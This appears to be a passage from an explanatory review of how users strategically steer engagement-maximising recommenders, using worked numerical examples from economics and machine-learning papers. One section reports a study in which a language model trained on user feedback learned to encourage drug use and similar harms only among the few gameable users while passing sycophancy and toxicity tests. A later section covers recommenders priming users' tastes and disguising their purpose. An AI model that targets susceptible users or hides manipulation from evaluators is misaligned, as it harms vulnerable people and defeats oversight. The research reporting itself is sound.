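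The other suggestion is to give users better ways to complain. If someone keeps telling the platform that its recommendations are wrong, the platform learns that none of its user models fits that person, and gets some idea of what is missing. But the feedback has to change what users are shown. "Not interested" was the most common explicit feedback in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, used by 21 of the 34 interviewees. One of them found that it removed only closely related posts, and began to use it less. Another kept getting posts about the anime series *Haikyuu!!* even after moving on to a new series and searching for that one.

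People can also steer with feedback buttons. One interviewee thought that marking many similar posts "Not interested" would bring up more niche content, so the button might express a wish for variety rather than dislike. In their draft, Cen and colleagues describe feedback as a signal that takes more effort to send, and note that such signals usually carry more information. They also say that feedback should take little effort, so that people prefer it to steering. These aims conflict because an easier button also makes false signals easier to send.

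### A platform with opposed interests

Cen and colleagues argue that platforms benefit from trust because they get more reliable data and keep more users. They acknowledge that a platform may have little reason to build trust if it profits greatly from steering, makes little use of its data for prediction, or has users who are unlikely to leave.

Whether users can leave matters a great deal in the version of the film platform that earns 5 from a click on a comedy and 1 from a click on a horror film. Suppose the platform shows everyone a fixed mix of films, regardless of their clicks, so that nobody has a reason to steer the recommendations. The payoffs below are for the user who likes four-fifths of the horror films and one-fifth of the comedies.

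| Share of horror in the feed | User's payoff | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Five-sixths | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the user has nowhere else to go, the platform earns most from a feed of only comedies, four-fifths of which the user dislikes. This feed meets the definition of trustworthy with κ = 0.2. If a competitor offers the user 0.7, the platform has to make five-sixths of the feed horror to keep them, and it loses 17% of its revenue compared with the comedy feed. A platform whose interests oppose the user's may therefore be willing to remove the user's reason to steer, but competition determines how high κ is. Better data would not lead this platform to offer more, because a fixed feed doesn't use clicks.

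A platform that wants honest data has to convince users that they no longer need to steer their recommendations. Real users respond to the algorithm they think they face, so if a platform improved its algorithm and they didn't believe it, they would go on hiding the comedies they like. Cen and colleagues leave perceptions of trustworthiness to later work.

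## How far ahead a user must look to steer a recommender that maximises engagement

The film-watching users in the previous section never act on impulse and care only about the long run. Many real users open an app for one thing, get drawn into another, and think more about the next video than about next month's feed. Shirali works out how far ahead such users must look before they benefit from steering a recommender that maximises viewing time.

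### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Shirali adopts Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model of users, in which an impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to each item before a reflective self ("system 2") can. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

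The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. A session therefore has two parts. For 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. The session then runs on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing, until one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The expected value of a visit is

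(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform makes its content more and more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer until a visit is no longer worthwhile, and then the user suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero value. If the platform had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.95, sessions would also have reached 20 items, but their value would have doubled to 20. A platform can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone, even if it wants its users to be happy.

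Moreish content isn't always bad. If v rose from 2 to 3 as p went from 0 to 1, the user would do best at a moreishness of about 0.68, where a visit is worth 14.7.

The user's only defence in this model is to stay away, because what they do during a session doesn't change the content. In Shirali's model, the algorithm responds to the user's behaviour, so the user can steer it.

### The user commits and the algorithm responds

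In Shirali's October 2025 paper, a session is a series of recommendations. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each one, and the impulsive self decides for how long. Everything the user watches or hears after one deliberate decision, including anything autoplayed, counts as a single item. The algorithm maximises the total time the user spends, with later time discounted.

There are two items, a and b. The tempting item, a, holds everyone's attention longer on average, so L(a) is greater than L(b). Some users get more value from b, so for them r(b) is greater than r(a). Others get more value from a, so recommending it both benefits them and increases engagement. One of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long lesson, while an engineer wants a quick answer, but the provider earns more from a long conversation with either.

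In this game, each kind of user first commits to a probability of accepting each item, and the algorithm then responds as well as it can. It has each kind's acceptance probabilities from past data, but it must infer which kind a given user is. It starts from each kind's share of the population and updates its estimate after every acceptance or refusal. Shirali assumes that everyone always accepts their favourite item, so users who prefer b choose only f(a), their probability of accepting a.

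Occasional refusals don't necessarily help. Even an algorithm that is certain a user prefers b will recommend a if f(a) × L(a) is greater than L(b). If a holds attention for two minutes and b for one, the user has to accept fewer than half of the a's to make the algorithm recommend b instead.

When the algorithm is uncertain, it follows a linear rule. Each kind of user has a number h, the extra viewing time that the algorithm expects from starting with a instead of b. The algorithm multiplies each h by the probability that the user is of that kind, adds up the results, and recommends a if the sum is zero or more. For people who prefer b,

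h = (f(a)L(a) − L(b)) / (1 − g f(a)),

where g is the algorithm's discount factor. The numerator is what the algorithm gains or loses each time it recommends a. Only people who prefer b ever refuse a, so the first refusal identifies them and the algorithm switches to b for good. Dividing by 1 − g f(a) adds up the gains or losses until then.

### The influence of other users

People who prefer b have to outweigh everyone else. Shirali calls the sum of the other users' contributions the margin. If a group makes up a share λ of all users, the algorithm starts with b when

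λ(L(b) − f(a)L(a)) / (1 − g f(a)) ≥ margin.

The values of f(a) that satisfy this condition form the group's steerable set. Refusing every a gives the group its best chance, so the set is non-empty exactly when λL(b) is at least the margin.

Suppose that the algorithm in the example with the two-minute item a and the one-minute item b has a discount factor of 0.9. If everyone who prefers a refuses b, each of them contributes L(a) = 2 to the margin, weighted by their share. People who prefer b can then get it from the start if they make up at least two-thirds of users. If people who prefer a accept both items, each of them contributes (2 − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the required share rises to 91%. Users who accept both items therefore make steering harder for others. They never refuse b, so an algorithm that started with b would never learn that they would stay longer with a.

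A group with a non-empty steerable set gets b without giving anything up. Its members commit to refusing a often enough that the algorithm starts with b and never shows a. They never actually have to refuse a, so even the most short-sighted members benefit. Small groups with unusual tastes rarely have this advantage.

### The critical horizon

When the steerable set is empty, the algorithm starts with a, and users who want b have to identify themselves by refusing it. Someone who refuses gets nothing from this recommendation and r(b) from each later one. Someone who accepts gets r(a) every time. If the user's discount factor is d, refusing is better when

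d × r(b)/(1 − d) > r(a)/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d > r(a)/r(b). The user's effective horizon must therefore satisfy

1/(1 − d) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

Shirali calls this minimum the burden of alignment. If b is worth 10 and a is worth 6, the user has to look more than 2.5 steps ahead, but if a is worth 9, this rises to more than 10 steps. The same condition applies if the session starts with a random item, as when someone follows a link to a video.

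The number can also be read as a session length. In a session of n recommendations with no discounting, refusing once gives the user 10(n − 1) and never refusing gives 9n, so steering leaves the user better off only in sessions of more than 10 recommendations. The user may also have to make up for the refused recommendation within each session, because Shirali lets the same person have different aims in different sessions, and the algorithm starts each one with information only on how common each aim is.

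Users whose horizon is too short keep accepting a, and their losses grow with every recommendation. Over 100 recommendations, a user who values a at 9 and b at 10 gets 900 by always accepting a and would get 990 by refusing it once. If a is worth only 6, the totals are 600 and 990. The table shows how the critical horizon depends on the value of a when b is worth 10.

| Value of a | Critical horizon (steps) | Loss per recommendation from not steering |
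|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1% |

The two right-hand columns are inverses. A user must look far ahead only when a is nearly as good as b, so a user who looks ten steps ahead and still doesn't steer is losing less than 10% per recommendation. Shirali describes the burden of looking ahead as potentially substantial, but in this model it is heaviest when the user has least to gain from each step. Small losses can still add up over hundreds of hours.

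These values have to be net of the user's time, because the horizon counts recommendations, not minutes. Suppose that, before counting time, b is worth 10 and a is worth 9, that b takes one minute and a takes two, and that a minute is worth 3 to the user elsewhere. The net values are then 7 for b and 3 for a, and the critical horizon falls from 10 steps to 1.75. If a's net value were negative, the reflective self would refuse it without any foresight. Users in Shirali's model therefore never knowingly start something they will regret, although people who underestimate how long a will take may do so.

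Whether ten steps is a long way to look ahead depends on why people discount the future. Haghtalab and colleagues mention two possible reasons. People may be unsure whether they will still be taking part later, or they may be biased towards the present. If the discount factor reflects only the chance of leaving, a horizon of ten means a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each recommendation. Many people scrolling through short videos probably stay for more than ten videos, but a strong bias towards the present could make their horizon much shorter. Shirali's paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how far ahead people look.

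### A button that costs something to press

Shirali then adds a button to the platform. Pressing it reduces the user's utility by c, perhaps through the effort of an extra click, and has no benefit in itself. The algorithm can detect who presses it. In equilibrium, only people who prefer b press the button when they see a, so a single press identifies them.

But the algorithm maximises viewing time, so it has no reason to show b to people who press the button and then watch a anyway. They still have to accept a less often than L(b)/L(a), or half the time if a holds attention twice as long. Their best plan is to press the button and accept a just below that limit. Without the button, they got nothing from the recommendation they used to identify themselves. Now they get r(a) × L(b)/L(a) − c on average. The critical horizon becomes

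(r(b) − r(a) × L(b)/L(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a)).

The table gives the result for items worth 10 and 9 and a button that costs 0.5. Without the button, the critical horizon is always 10.

| How long a holds attention compared with b | Critical horizon with the button (steps) |
|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 6 |
| 5 times as long | 8.7 |
| 10 times as long | 9.6 |
| 18 times as long or more | 10 (not worth pressing) |

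The button therefore helps least when temptation is strongest. Shirali says that even a small, costly signal can significantly reduce the burden, which is true when a is only moderately more tempting than b. But the percentage reduction is always smaller than L(b)/L(a). When a holds attention ten times as long as b, even a free button would shorten the horizon by only 9%.

The button helps more when pressing it has a lower cost. In the first row of the table, removing the cost would reduce the critical horizon from 6 to 5.5. Economists usually expect a signal's cost to make it believable by deterring people who would fake it, but here people who prefer a have no reason to pose as people who prefer b. Real "Not interested" buttons take almost no effort to press, but they reduce the critical horizon only if the platform acts on them.

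Shirali also states that using the button can enlarge a group's steerable set, making it easier to get b from the start. But the theorem's formula implies the opposite when the margin is positive, because the algorithm loses little by trying a first if members of the group identify themselves with a single press. The button therefore helps people who have to identify themselves, but it doesn't help groups avoid having to do so.

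### Is a far-sighted algorithm easier to steer?

Shirali finds that an algorithm can be easier to influence if it plans far ahead. Suppose that people who prefer b refuse only some of the a's. The algorithm then takes longer to identify these people, and until it does, it loses viewing time on average with each a it recommends. An algorithm that plans far ahead gives more weight to these later losses, so a lower rate of refusal is enough to make it start with b.

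This reasoning assumes a fixed, positive margin. Even then, a more far-sighted algorithm can enlarge the steerable set only if that set isn't empty. If a group can't get b from the start by refusing every a, making the algorithm more far-sighted won't change that, because the condition λL(b) ≥ margin doesn't include the algorithm's discount factor.

But the margin can depend on that discount factor. In the example with two-minute and one-minute items, suppose 80% of users prefer b. The table shows the largest share of a's those users can accept and still get b from the start.

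| Algorithm's effective horizon | The other 20% refuse b | The other 20% accept both items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 32% | They can't get b from the start |

When the others refuse b, the margin stays at 0.4 and Shirali's result holds. When they accept both items, the margin rises from 0.2 to 2, because a more far-sighted algorithm gives more weight to the viewing time it would lose by never learning that they prefer a. At a horizon of 10, they also benefit from accepting both, since this makes the algorithm start with a. Once everyone has adapted, the most far-sighted algorithm in this example is therefore the hardest to steer, even though four-fifths of users want b.

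The critical horizon doesn't change in either case. A single refusal reveals that the user prefers b, and the algorithm then switches to b no matter how far ahead it plans.

### Four demanding assumptions

In Shirali's model, the reflective self always decides whether to engage. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse can also make that decision and keep the user going to the next item. Users in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) choose items by a weighted combination of "enrichment", meaning what they really want, and temptation, so the two selves don't have separate tasks and temptation can affect every choice.

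Weak self-control can make steering impossible. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76% of the time. That figure covers television and social media in general, not single recommendations, but suppose a user tries to refuse every a and fails 76% of the time. If a holds attention for two minutes, recommending it yields 1.52 minutes on average, compared with one minute for b. The algorithm would keep recommending a even if it had exact information about what the user wanted, so the user's foresight would not help. Steering would be possible only if a held attention less than about 1.3 times as long as b.

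Software might help people keep their commitments. *SwitchTube* tests an interface that lets YouTube users switch between more and less tempting versions of the app. It identifies four situations in which switching helped, but raises the concern that people may not keep a commitment they can easily undo.

The model also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets refusals correctly. *Compass* (2026), a paper on tools for adjusting social media feeds, describes people who instead work out what they want from a feed by reflecting on it over time. They repeatedly use controls such as "show less" without a clear idea of what these do, while their ordinary behaviour keeps pulling the feed away from their stated preferences.

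If the algorithm needs k refusals before it switches, the user gets nothing k times in a row, and the condition for steering becomes

d^k > r(a)/r(b).

If a user must refuse five times instead of once, the critical horizon rises from 10 steps to about 48 when the items are worth 10 and 9, and from 2.5 to about 10 when they are worth 10 and 6. A platform that waits before using new data, as Haghtalab and colleagues propose, would likewise lengthen the horizon needed for honest steering if the user refuses every a during the wait.

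Steering a real recommender may well take more than one refusal. Shirali's algorithm infers a user's type from whether they engage and does not use how long they stay. Commercial recommenders also learn from viewing time, which the impulsive self controls. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. A few deliberate refusals could therefore have little effect on a recommender that also learns from hours of impulsive viewing.

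A refusal is also informative only if similar users behave the same way. The model treats all users of one type as one player with one strategy, which the algorithm has learned. Someone who refuses item a when others with the same tastes accept it can't count on the algorithm to infer the reason.

Refusing one of two items amounts to asking for the other, but a refusal rules out very little on a platform with thousands of topics. An algorithm needs at least ten yes-or-no responses to tell apart a thousand kinds of user. If all ten were refusals that brought the user nothing, the critical horizon for items worth 10 and 9 would be about 95 steps. Shirali also leaves out creators, who may produce more of whatever the algorithm favours.

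Tastes are fixed too, so although users have to work to get what they want, the recommender can't change what that is.

### Who moves first

Shirali's results depend on users leading. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whoever adapts more slowly becomes the leader. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers gain little from getting past today's filter and have to consider how the filter will react to their emails, which makes them the leaders. Most people probably change their viewing habits more slowly than platforms update their recommendations, which supports Shirali's assumption.

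However, the platform can choose how often it updates. It can take the lead by updating less often, but it may not want to. Zrnic and colleagues show that when applicants try to raise their scores under logistic regression, a standard prediction method, both sides do better if the applicants lead, but they don't show this for recommenders.

Users may not need to commit formally to get the benefits of leading. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a player who faces a learning algorithm over many rounds. The algorithm is "no-regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well as if it had always used its best single action. Under mild conditions, the player can earn almost as much per round as a leader would by repeating the leader's strategy until the algorithm adapts. But the result does not discount later payoffs, so it guarantees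 little to someone who will leave or lose patience before the algorithm has learned.

The number of items also matters. Deng and colleagues prove that a player can't beat the leader's payoff in the long run if the learner has only two actions. With three or more, the player can do better in some games against a learner that favours whichever action has worked best so far. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that a profitable plan may involve putting the learner in situations that a fixed strategy would never produce. A user with a large catalogue might therefore gain by changing their behaviour over time, which Shirali's model doesn't allow, but they would need a much more complicated plan.

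Users generally have less power in models where the platform commits first. In Haupt and colleagues' game, the recommender that does so at least has the same goal as its users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) considers a recommender that maximises engagement and can show popular items, which are moderately valuable to everyone, or niche items, which are very valuable to a few people and of little value to most. In Shirali's account of models like this one, users simply choose the best item on offer each time, and maximising engagement can leave them much worse off than necessary.

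In other models, users look ahead but only the platform can commit to a plan. In *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), the platform decides in advance when to reveal information that a user wants, and the user can't promise to stay or threaten to leave. The platform has to make waiting worthwhile at every moment. If it is more patient than the user, it gains by revealing some information early, which keeps the user there until a later stage, when their attention is easier to hold.

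*Engagement Maximization* (2022) describes a similar platform, whose users value information but dislike delay. The platform can make them stay longer by sending rarer and more informative signals. In one example, it can do this until the user is only just willing to continue and gains nothing overall from the visit.

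## Whether users' foresight removes the incentive to manipulate

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of user tampering, the users couldn't look ahead. If they could, one might expect them to resist, and a recommender that lost clicks as a result to give up trying to change their tastes. This argument has five premises:

1. Users notice the influence.
2. Their response costs the recommender more than it gains from the influence.
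3. Responding is worth the cost to them.
4. The recommender learns how they respond.
5. It can't single out the users who won't respond.

Each premise holds in some circumstances. The last is the weakest, because a recommender's whole purpose is to treat people differently.

### How many users have to refuse

In a hypothetical example, a recommender can show neutral content, which gets 0.6 clicks per user now and 0.6 later, or priming content, which gets only 0.4 now but changes users' tastes so that the recommender gets 0.9 later. With passive users and one later period, the discounted total is 0.4 + 0.9δ for priming content and 0.6 + 0.6δ for neutral content, where δ is the recommender's discount factor. Priming gives the higher total if δ is greater than 2/3.

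Now suppose that a share s of users see what the priming content is for and refuse it. They don't click now, and because their tastes stay the same, they earn the recommender 0.6 later. Priming pays only if

(1 − s)(0.3δ − 0.2) > 0.6s.

The left side is the gain from passive users, and the right side is the clicks lost when the others refuse. Even if the later period counts as much as the present, the recommender gains only 0.1 per passive user and loses 0.6 per refusal. It therefore never benefits from priming once s exceeds 1/7, so about 14% of users can protect everyone.

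This protection holds only when there is one later period. If there are many, the recommender gains 0.3 from each passive user in every later period, but it still loses 0.6 only once from each refusal. A recommender that looks far enough ahead will therefore prime its users whenever s is below 1.

The result changes again if the users who refuse also leave for good. The recommender then loses 0.6 per departed user in every later period too, and once these users make up a third of all users, priming can't produce a net gain at any horizon. The table shows the effective horizon beyond which priming produces a net gain when there is no last period.

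| Share of users who refuse | They refuse once and stay | They leave for good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 steps | 1.7 steps |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 3.7 | Never pays |
| 90% | 19.7 | Never pays |

The limit of one third depends on how much priming increases later clicks. If priming raised them from 0.6 to 0.66 instead of 0.9, losing 9% of users would be enough to deter it. Manipulation is therefore easier to deter when it is less profitable.

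This argument also assumes that refusing protects the user's tastes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing an article changed users whether or not they clicked on it. If that were true here, users who refused would earn the recommender 0 now but still earn it 0.9 later, as other users do. With one later period, a quarter of users would have to refuse to deter priming, instead of a seventh, and they would gain nothing by refusing.

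### Noticing the influence

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that offers products one at a time to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some bad products are "glossy" at first, meaning their flaws don't show yet. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that let new players succeed early. The platform can use data on similar people to tell which products are glossy. The user knows that glossy products exist but doesn't realise that the platform can identify them.

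While a product is glossy, the user gets no bad news about it and becomes more confident that it is good. Suppose the user initially gives a product a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. If the gloss never wears off, the user's estimate rises over time towards

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%,

even if the product is worthless. The platform sets its price equal to the user's estimate, so it earns more as the user becomes more mistaken.

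The outcome depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform does better by directing the user to good products, and both sides benefit from its data. If it lasts a long time, the platform promotes glossy products and the user is worse off than if the platform had no such data. A larger catalogue can then leave the user even worse off, because it is more likely to contain a glossy product.

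Changed tastes may be an extreme case of misleading appeal that lasts. Someone whose tastes have changed may enjoy the new content and never discover a problem, whereas someone who buys a bad product eventually finds out. Few of the people surveyed about steering their feeds seemed to watch for changes in their tastes.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, states that this kind of manipulation would be impossible if users were fully rational and understood what platforms know. In the 2024 version, one way such users could prevent it is by treating any offer other than the product they currently think best as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its extra information. Users would need to know only what an honest platform would have offered, not which products were glossy.

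Users who distrust every unexpected offer also miss the good ones, which are what make the platform's data useful when gloss wears off quickly. This strategy is also hard to apply to a feed, where surprising recommendations are part of the appeal and users rarely know what they would have been shown without manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation can last once people get used to platforms that have so much data on them.

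### What it costs to resist

A user who recognises the influence may still decide that resisting isn't worthwhile. In Shirali's model, that decision depends on whether the user looks further ahead than the critical horizon. In the priming example, each user is also a tiny part of the audience, so no single refusal changes what the recommender does. Refusers protect passive users as a side effect, but people will refuse only if doing so is worthwhile for themselves.

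Leaving for good deters the recommender more than refusing does, but the user usually gives up more too. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) discusses how Alphabet and Meta make their platforms harder to leave. For example, people can sign in to many other websites with a Google or Facebook account, so closing the account affects much more than one feed. The paper does not consider it manipulation to offer a service people value highly, even though doing so keeps them on the platform.

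How hard it is for users to leave determines which column of the table applies. If half of all users would leave over priming, the recommender never benefits from it, but if leaving is too much trouble and those users only refuse, any recommender that looks four steps ahead benefits from priming.

### Whether the recommender finds out

A recommender that learns by trial and error will find that priming loses clicks if the users it learns from respond as real users would. But a company can train it on simulated users, who never refuse anything if they are passive. The recommender will then learn to prime users and keep doing so after release until real refusals change its estimates. Data from real users can also mislead, because people who steer their recommendations may behave differently under a new algorithm.

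If users leave a year after the priming began, a recommender that counts only the next month's clicks won't include their departure in its measure. A longer horizon can capture such losses, as with clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it also makes slower forms of influence possible.

Even when users aren't strategic, a recommender can take a very long time to learn how past viewing affects their choices. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models users whose preferences depend on the share of each kind of item in their viewing history. To see how someone who has watched 100 comedies behaves when half of their history is horror, the recommender has to get them to watch 100 horror films. The next change takes longer because the history is now twice as long. If every test requires some item's share to rise by at least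 half of the total, 20 tests take more than 3,000 rounds and 40 take more than 11 million. These lower bounds hold even if the recommender can force users to pick particular items.

Agarwal and Brown also show that a recommender can learn quickly if preferences follow simple enough rules, because it can then predict behaviour it hasn't observed. Slow learning doesn't clearly favour either side. A recommender that can't learn how users resist may keep manipulating them, but it may also fail to discover which manipulations would work.

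### Customers who foresee how a firm will use their data

Economists have studied a similar problem in pricing. Taylor (2004), in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information*, considers two firms that sell different goods to the same people. Customers who value one good highly are more likely to value the other highly, so the first firm can sell the second a list of its customers, and the second can charge them more.

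The following numbers illustrate Taylor's model. Each good is worth either $10 or $4 to a customer and costs nothing to make. Each customer has their own probability of valuing a good at $10, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If customers don't foresee the sale of the list, the first firm charges $10 and half the customers buy. The second firm then charges these buyers $10 and everyone else $4. If customers do foresee the sale, in equilibrium one in six of those who value both goods at $10 refuse the first one, hoping to pass for people who would pay only $4 for the second. This is just enough to make the list worthless.

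| Situation | First firm's revenue per customer |
|---|---|
| Customers don't foresee the sale of the list | $5.33, including $0.33 for the list |
| The firm can't sell the list | $5.00 |
| Customers foresee the sale of the list | $4.44 |

If customers are foresighted, the firm would therefore prefer to promise never to sell its list. Taylor also describes a related result by Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian, who found that a monopolist benefits from basing prices on past purchases if customers are naive, but not if they are sophisticated.

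This supports the idea that foresight can remove an incentive to exploit people, but foresight doesn't always benefit them. In the illustration, the second firm charges everyone $10. Customers who value only the second firm's good at $10 would have paid $4 if nobody had foreseen the sale of the list. With other numbers, customers do benefit, because the first firm lowers its price to stop them from refusing.

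### When only some people look ahead

In Taylor's model, either every customer foresees the sale or none does. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate*, consider a mixed population. Competing firms set an advertised price and a hidden fee. Naive customers ignore the fee when choosing a product and end up paying it, while sophisticated customers avoid it. Hidden fees also waste resources, and the waste grows faster than the fee.

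Suppose half of the customers are naive and half are sophisticated, and a hidden fee of *a* dollars wastes *a*²/200 dollars per customer. Firms that can't tell the groups apart then set a fee of $50, and competition for the profits pushes the advertised price $12.50 below the cost of production. Firms that can tell them apart charge naive customers a fee of $100 and sophisticated ones nothing.

| | Naive customers pay | Sophisticated customers pay |
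|---|---|---|
| Firms can't tell them apart | Cost + $37.50 | Cost − $12.50 |
| Firms can tell them apart | Cost + $50 | Cost |

Both groups pay $12.50 more when firms can tell them apart. Naive customers no longer benefit from being grouped with people who avoid the fee, and sophisticated customers lose a discount that naive ones funded. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that in comparable models where customers are rational but differ in other ways, firms' information about customers never lowers total welfare.

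They cite two studies that suggest firms already target people in this way. In one, lenders promoted more expensive mortgages to less sophisticated groups. In the other, credit-card companies sent less educated people offers that postponed more of the costs. But they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that firms base offers on naivety itself.

A platform may not need data to separate naive users from sophisticated ones. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024), users sort themselves by choosing a plan. Adverts carry information about whether a product suits the viewer, but naive users underestimate how often an advert makes an unsuitable product look good. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of suiting someone, and an advert looks promising 80% of the time if it does and 40% if it doesn't. After seeing a promising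 advert, a sophisticated user raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, while a naive user who thinks the 40% figure is 20% raises it to 80%.

The platform can offer either a free plan with adverts or a paid plan without them. Unless naive users are nearly as well informed as sophisticated ones, it offers a free plan with so many adverts that only naive users join. The platform earns its money from these users, so losing the sophisticated ones doesn't deter it. Sophisticated users are still harmed, because naive users' inflated demand raises the product's price for everyone. If the platform can offer a wider range of plans, it typically sells sophisticated users a subscription and gives naive ones a plan with many adverts.

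If every user were fully rational, the platform would show no adverts, so foresight removes the incentive to manipulate when everyone has it. When only some users have it, the platform designs one product for them and another for the rest.

### Language models that target susceptible users

In the priming example, a recommender that can tell users apart primes only the passive ones and shows neutral content to those who would refuse, so it loses nothing. Because the others' foresight doesn't affect passive users, priming them benefits the recommender under the same conditions as when everyone was passive. With one later period, the discount factor must again be above 2/3.

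Users who refuse priming content may help the recommender find the users it can exploit. Each refusal identifies someone the recommender should leave alone, so after a while most of the users who have never refused are exploitable. People who don't want priming content benefit from being identified, because the recommender then stops offering it to them, whereas customers in Taylor's model benefit from being mistaken for another type.

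Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a learning system can find such people without anyone telling it to. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive feedback, like a thumbs-up, from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only some of these users were "gameable", meaning that they gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

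Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and to respond appropriately to almost everyone else. The researchers' background descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted these users when such hints were left out. In the priming example, a recommender that treats everyone alike stops priming when a seventh or a third of users resist. Here, the 98% of users who didn't reward manipulation didn't deter the model, because it lost nothing by responding appropriately to them.

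Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored about the same for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues think training on users' feedback makes targeting individuals easier than training on paid raters' feedback does. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, but in a conversation with a user it can pick up cues about that person.

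Other language models simulated the users in the experiment, and the researchers chose what the gameable users would reward. The experiment also doesn't show user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, because the therapy conversations were one reply long and the model exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. The researchers tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. The results are strong evidence that resistance by most users doesn't protect the rest, but much weaker evidence about planned changes to users' tastes.

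### Foreseeing a change in one's own tastes

Users who foresee that a recommender will change their tastes may not object. As the conspiracy-theory example showed, they resist only if they put their present tastes first. Suppose clicks in the priming example measure how much users enjoy the content at the time. A user who adds up this enjoyment makes the same calculation as the recommender, and will choose to be primed if their discount factor is above 2/3.

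It isn't clear that users should judge influence by their present tastes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways for an AI system to judge influence over a person whose preferences change, and a user who looks ahead faces the same choice. The table applies all eight to the same conspiracy-theory example, in which the first exposure turns a user they call Bob into a believer.

| Tastes used to judge the outcome | Should Bob accept the first conspiracy theory? | Main weakness |
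|---|---|---|
| His tastes at each moment | Yes, if more than two steps remain | Favours becoming easier to please |
| His final tastes | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| His initial tastes | No | Leaves no room to change his mind |
| The tastes he would develop without the system | No | Rules out help in improving on them |
| His tastes at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | No | May rule out almost everything |
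| His present tastes, looking only at the next step | No | Misses delayed harm |
| One set of tastes chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of tastes he could have, all of which must approve | No | Often allows only inaction |

Under most of these standards, Bob should refuse, which seems right for conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could apply to someone who finds classical music unbearable at first and comes to love it, and a user who always refused would never develop that taste. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable.

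Judging by a person's initial tastes can also lead to an outcome that is bad by their later tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. By his initial tastes, he should accept the encouragement, but he would then regret it at every later step.

Users who look ahead protect whatever tastes they have when they start doing so, including any that a recommender has already given them. If Bob starts looking ahead only after a recommender has led him to believe in conspiracy theories, he will resist anything that might change his mind back.

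Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard works in every case. They note that people can still help friends whose preferences change, in ways that most would find acceptable. A user could be similarly pragmatic and accept some changes while refusing others, but it would be hard for a recommender to infer from clicks alone which changes the user had agreed to.

### How foresight can make things worse

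Strategic users give a recommender a reason to hide how it learns. If all users were passive, it would gain nothing by hiding this, since nobody would act on the information. In the version of the priming example with one later period, if the recommender values both periods equally and 20% of users would refuse priming content if they recognised it, neutral content earns 1.20 clicks per user in total and priming earns 1.16. The recommender therefore doesn't use priming. If it can disguise the content so that half of these users miss its purpose, priming earns 1.23, more than neutral content.

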